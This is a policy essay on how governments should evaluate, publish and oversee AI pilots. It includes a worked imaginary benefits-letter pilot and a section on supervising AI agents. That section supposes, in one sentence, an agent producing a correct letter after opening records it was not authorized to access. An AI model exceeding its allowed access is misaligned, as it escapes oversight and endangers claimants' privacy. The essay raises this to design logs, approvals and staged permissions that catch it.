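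Guidance alone has not produced good evaluation plans. The Evaluation Task Force (2026) reported that the share of major government projects with good plans rose from 8% in 2019 to 34% in 2025, but about two thirds of these projects, the government's most closely watched, still lacked one. Major projects must also publish their business cases, including the evaluation plans, according to the *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan*, but most AI pilots are too small to be covered.

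### Who appoints and pays the evaluator

People who built a tool, sold it or promised savings from it have a reason to judge it favorably. Kuehnert and colleagues found that suppliers' own forms contained too little information to rely on, and they recommend adding independent audits and direct testing.

A claim that an evaluator is independent needs checking. Dudley found that cloud computing companies pay the supposedly independent assessors who verify their security claims for the US government. Hiring a consultancy to evaluate a pilot can create a similar problem, because a firm that wants the next contract has to stay on good terms with the department whose pilot it is judging. British departments issued outside evaluation contracts worth at least £84 million in 2019–20, according to the National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021).

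Government's own researchers face pressure too. The University of Bristol's *The Experience and Impact of Government Social Researchers* draws on 43 interviews and focus groups. It starts from the premise that these researchers often work under significant organisational and political constraints. This premise is weaker evidence than a finding would be.

In a workable arrangement, a central unit would choose and pay the evaluator. The department could correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions, and the evaluator would have the right to publish. The evaluator would also need access to raw data, since the French committee on video surveillance lacked basic figures even though it had an independent chair.

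A fully independent evaluation costs money, and outside evaluators need time to understand the work. For a low-risk tool, a registered evaluation plan can provide some of the benefits of independence. Blumenau and colleagues point out that a plan fixed in advance can protect analysts from pressure to change their methods when the findings are unflattering.

### Deadlines, and what happens when agencies miss them

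British departments are supposed to publish findings within 12 weeks of agreeing the final outputs. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation Registry FAQs* apply this rule to pilots and trials. But the 12 weeks start only when the department accepts that the report is final, so a department that dislikes a report can delay publication by continuing to comment on it. The Redbox evaluation appeared 18 months after the trial ended and could, in principle, still have met the deadline.

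Compliance was poor when auditors last asked, in 2021. Six of 16 chief analysts told the National Audit Office that they could publish evaluations on time in only some or a limited number of cases. The Public Accounts Committee later observed that ministers make the final decision on whether to publish an evaluation.

Since 28 April 2026, UK law has required researchers who test medicines to publish a summary within 12 months of the end of the trial, a deadline they cannot postpone by redrafting the report. The MRC, which funds medical research in Britain, expects timely summaries from other kinds of trial as well. It also explains that many leading medical journals will consider a trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. Nobody enforces registration in this way for government pilots, because a department can announce its results through its own press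 office.

Many organisations miss disclosure deadlines even when the law sets them. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that US law had required results from 4,209 registered clinical trials. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% in total, whether on time or late. The government could have fined the sponsors that missed the deadline, but it had not.

Britain has a comparable case outside medicine. Departments have a legal duty to review certain regulations within five years of introducing them. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) gives the number of overdue reviews:

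| Date | Overdue reviews |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | more than 80 |
| December 2025 | 47 |
| May 2026 | 47 |

The committee, which scrutinises the evidence behind regulation, had published a list of overdue reviews by department and written to the officials in charge. The environment department cut its backlog from ten to one, but the energy department missed two of its own deadlines. Naming departments publicly probably helped at first, but new reviews became overdue as departments cleared old ones.

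Financial pressure may be more effective. If a department repeatedly fails to register evaluations, the Evaluation Task Force can report it to the statistics regulator and to the Treasury officials who control the department's budget. Such follow-up used to be rare. In Global Government Forum's *What you find when you evaluate the effectiveness of government spending*, the auditors describe poor checks on whether departments met evaluation requirements and "little consequence if not". The Evaluation Task Force now plans to attach evaluation conditions to the 2027 spending settlement and track how many of them departments meet.

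The Treasury could refuse to fund wider use of an AI tool until the results of its pilot are public. This would work only for pilots that a department wants to expand. A department that has dropped a tool would not lose funding by withholding the results, so getting them published would require another mechanism.

### Putting results where overseers will see them

The Public Accounts Committee proposed such a route several years ago. According to Markson, in *Public site for government evaluations delayed due to resourcing issues*, the committee asked for a tracker of evaluations with planned publication dates and an explanation for any evaluation a department delayed or withheld. The government developed the Evaluation Registry partly in response.

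The registry held more than 2,000 evaluations by June 2026. This total does not show how many evaluations departments failed to enter, so it cannot be used to measure compliance. Only central departments have to enter their evaluations. Entry is optional for agencies and other public bodies, so a police force can test facial recognition without recording the evaluation in the registry.

A pilot that nobody evaluates will not appear in the evaluation registry, and the AI registers list tools without their results. Linking the two would fix much of this. Britain's transparency records and the US inventory could each gain four fields: the main result, a link to the evaluation, the date the pilot ended and the reason it ended. The agency could pick the reason from a short list, such as errors, cost, legal problems or a better product, and add a sentence of explanation.

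Entries are useful even when agencies leave the results blank, because they show which results are missing. DeVito and colleagues could count the medical trials with missing results only because each trial was recorded when it began.

A register helps only if somebody looks at it. The committee's tracker is the closest existing proposal for bringing pilots to legislators' attention. A department could go further by writing to the committee that oversees it when a pilot starts and when it ends. US agencies listed 440 pilots for 2025, so two letters about each would make 880, most of them about minor software. Limiting the requirement to pilots that affect people's rights or cost a lot would keep the number of letters manageable.

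Ministers might later treat the committee's silence as consent, so the notice should be for information only, with no deadline for objections.

### Measuring again after a change

The UK government's advice to repeat evaluations applies when a tool is extended to more users as well as when it gets a new model. Pilot staff are often volunteers with a help desk on call, and later users may lack both the interest and the support.

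Changes to the model are harder to notice. Kuehnert and colleagues found that many suppliers build on another company's model and lack access to details of how it works, so a supplier may not know what an update changed. The agency's contract should at least require notice of any update and continued access to the old version for a few weeks.

During those weeks the agency can run a quick test of the new version and then a slower one. It first runs the new version on several hundred old cases with known correct answers, which takes hours, and holds back the update if the error rate has risen by more than an agreed margin. It then holds a small lottery among staff to decide who uses the new version, which shows whether the work itself has changed. The second test is needed because staff may check less carefully as the tool improves, and the old cases cannot show this.

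### A one-page record for an imaginary pilot

Suppose a benefits agency tests an AI tool that drafts letters about changes to people's payments. A caseworker edits and sends each draft. The agency randomly selects which letters get an AI draft. It defines a serious error as a wrong amount, a wrong date or missing information about appeal rights.

| Line | What the agency enters | What a committee could ask |
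|---|---|---|
| Tool | Drafts payment letters; supplier's March 2026 version, unchanged throughout | Would the agency be buying the same version? |
| Decision | Whether to give it to all 2,000 caseworkers in January 2027 | Has the agency already signed a contract? |
| Plan | Registered 2 March 2026; one amendment on 20 April | Had anyone seen results before the amendment? |
| Test for wider use | Letters take at least 2 minutes less, and the data rule out a rise of 1 percentage point in serious errors | Who chose 1 point, and did they consult claimants? |
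| Limit for stopping early | Serious errors above 5% in any week | Who had the authority to stop it? |
| Size | 150 caseworkers, 40,000 letters, 13 April to 3 July | Which offices and claimants did the agency leave out? |
| Comparison | Half the letters, by lottery, had no AI draft | How often did staff ignore the lottery? |
| Evaluator | Analysts from another department, with funding from the Treasury | What did the supplier ask them to change? |
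| Time per letter | 14 minutes without AI, 10 with it, from system logs | Does this include time spent correcting letters later? |
| Serious errors | 2.0% without AI, 3.0% with it, in a blind check of 3,100 letters from each half | Which claimants received the faulty letters? |
| Harm | The agency corrected every faulty letter in the sample | What about the letters that nobody checked? |
| Cost | £240,000 for the pilot; £900,000 a year at full use | Is that price in writing? |
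| Outcome | No wider use; most extra errors were in letters about overpayments | Will the agency test the tool on other letters only? |
| Publication | Full report 25 September; security tests in a confidential annex | Who has read the annex? |

The agency could truthfully announce that its tool cuts drafting time by 29%, but that would leave out the increase in serious errors in the record. If the agency sends 1.2 million letters a year, the tool would save 80,000 hours and about 12,000 more letters would contain serious errors. Some people might accept that tradeoff. The agency had to decide what it would accept when it set its test for wider use, before the results could influence its decision.

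The plausible range for the rise in errors is 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, so the tool fails the test because a one-point rise can't be ruled out. If the tool had made no difference to errors, checking 3,100 letters from each half would have given the agency an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large. A committee that saw a plan to check only 200 could have objected before the pilot began that the sample was too small.

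The question about unchecked letters may be the most urgent. The agency sent about 20,000 letters drafted with AI and checked 3,100 of them. At an error rate of 3%, roughly 500 of the other 16,900 would contain a serious mistake, and the claimants who received them may not know.

### Objections from the agencies

Much of what the imaginary pilot revealed would remain useful after the model was replaced. The agency now has a baseline error rate, a set of checked letters for testing the next version and a warning about overpayments, so testing that version would take far less time than testing the first. Officials often complain that a model will be out of date before the evaluation appears. That can be true when the evaluation measures slow outcomes such as employment, but this pilot took 12 weeks.

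Publication might also discourage people from trying things. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) offers some indirect support for this, from interviews with six officials in Germany about digital projects. Some described "self-censorship", in which teams shrank projects before showing them to the units that check compliance. Those officials were worried about internal vetoes, but public embarrassment could have a similar effect.

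Exempting proofs of concept would remove much of the burden, since no real cases depend on them. A public record of a failed pilot would also be less alarming if every pilot had a public record. Failures now attract attention partly because they emerge through leaks or freedom-of-information requests. Ministers would still have to avoid punishing teams that report bad news, which no disclosure rule can guarantee.

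Many small agencies have no evaluators. British civil servants can get free advice from a panel of more than 140 experts, but the Evaluation Task Force counts just over 90 sessions since 2021. That is fewer than 20 a year, which would be too few if every AI pilot needed help. Agencies that test the same product could share one plan and one evaluator. Ten councils with 32 caseworkers each could together run a lottery for access to the tool, which none could do alone, and they would also learn whether the tool works better in some places than in others.

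Staff have a reason to game a target whether or not it is public. A caseworker who knows that the agency wants to cut two minutes from each letter can send drafts without reading them. This is why the imaginary test measures errors as well as time, and why the evaluator draws the sample after staff have sent the letters. The agency should publish the threshold but keep the test cases secret so that the supplier can't tune the tool to pass them.

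An agency can also game an evaluation more subtly by setting a target before the pilot that it cannot miss, such as half of users being satisfied. Pre-registration does not prevent this, but it lets an auditor or a committee see the target while there is still time to object that it is too easy.

### Confidential annexes and publication in stages

Some results should stay secret, at least for a while, but the current British rules allow departments to keep an entire evaluation secret. The Evaluation Task Force does not require a department to register or publish an evaluation that would be exempt from a freedom-of-information request. Possible exemptions include commercial interests and the formulation of government policy.

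The policy exemption could cover many pilots, because they are meant to inform decisions that ministers have not yet made. The law requires officials to weigh the public interest before they rely on the exemption, but if an evaluation is not in the registry, people outside government do not know there is anything to challenge.

The task force already has a better rule for major projects. Even a sensitive project gets a minimal public entry, unless its name or basic details are secret. The same approach would suit AI pilots. A pilot's existence and main results would be public, and a confidential annex would hold details such as which weapons a scanner misses or which answers raise a fraud score.

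Auditors and the relevant regulator would read the annex, and committee members could do so on agreed terms. The public page would give the legal ground for secrecy, the names of the bodies that had read the annex and a date for reviewing it. Committee members could not openly use what they learned from the annex, so it would help if the auditor published one sentence on whether the public results fairly reflect it.

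Publishing in stages deals with a different difficulty, which is that some results are ready long before others. An agency could follow a timetable like this:

- Before the pilot starts, it publishes the first half of the record, including the test for wider use.
- Four weeks after the pilot ends, it publishes a figure for every registered measure, or "not yet known".
- After 12 weeks, it publishes the full evaluation.
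- After a year, it reports on appeals and other delayed harm, and reviews the annex.

In the telehealth trial, "not yet known" beside the cost would have warned readers of the early figures that half the case was missing.

### When the piloted system is an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions between them. In the benefits agency, an agent might open a claim, look up the person's earnings, recalculate the payment, write the letter and send it, all without a caseworker editing a draft.

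Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and one mistake is enough to spoil the case, then:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of cases would go wrong. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, and errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, so the true share could be considerably lower. Either way, evaluators have to judge finished cases. They also need the log of steps, because an agent can produce a correct letter after opening records it wasn't authorized to access.

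*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of more than 1,300 papers found no benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that met all the criteria for use by a public body. The tasks had to be realistic, come from public administration, and depend on one another as the steps of a real process do. The benchmark also had to measure cost and fairness between groups. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

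The researchers had a language model classify the papers and compared its answers with their own on a small sample. The model applied a stricter test of relevance to the public sector than they did, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark. Developers may also have published new ones since. But the figures for cost and fairness are so low that an agency should not accept a supplier's benchmark score in place of a pilot.

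Approval procedures may fit agents badly too. The officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed said that events such as a new project or a new kind of data trigger oversight, which is generally not treated as a continuing task once a project is approved. An agent makes new choices in every case, so the researchers argue for continuous supervision, much of it by the staff whose work the agent does. Their reasoning seems right, but six interviews in one country are thin support for it, especially since the officials came from a course that one of the researchers coordinated.

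Staff cannot watch everything, however. If an agent handles 500 cases a day in 40 steps each, a person who spent ten seconds on each of the 20,000 steps would need more than 55 hours to review one day's work. A more practical design would make the agent pause before any action that is hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment, and have staff check a random sample of finished cases from start to end.

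A pilot can also expand the agent's powers gradually. The agent first works on copies of cases, with no effect on anyone. It then proposes actions for a caseworker to approve, and later acts alone where mistakes are easy to undo. Each stage needs its own comparison group and test for moving to the next. The limits for stopping the agent have to take effect automatically, because it could repeat a mistake in hundreds of cases before the weekly error count arrives.

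The one-page record would need some extra lines for an agent:

- the systems it could read and the systems it could change
- the share of cases it finished without help
- how often staff stepped in, and why
- how many actions it took that nobody could reverse
- the cost per finished case

Pilot evaluations should report cost separately because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, it can differ between agent systems by orders of magnitude. Failed attempts also cost money, so an agent that costs 40 pence per attempt and finishes 80% of cases costs 50 pence per finished case, not counting the cost of dealing with the unfinished ones.

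The rule on fresh measurement also has to cover the systems an agent can reach, as well as its model. If the agency connects a tested agent to the payment system, the agent can do damage that was impossible during the pilot, even if its model is unchanged. The registered plan should therefore list every system the agent can reach and require a new test before the agency adds another.
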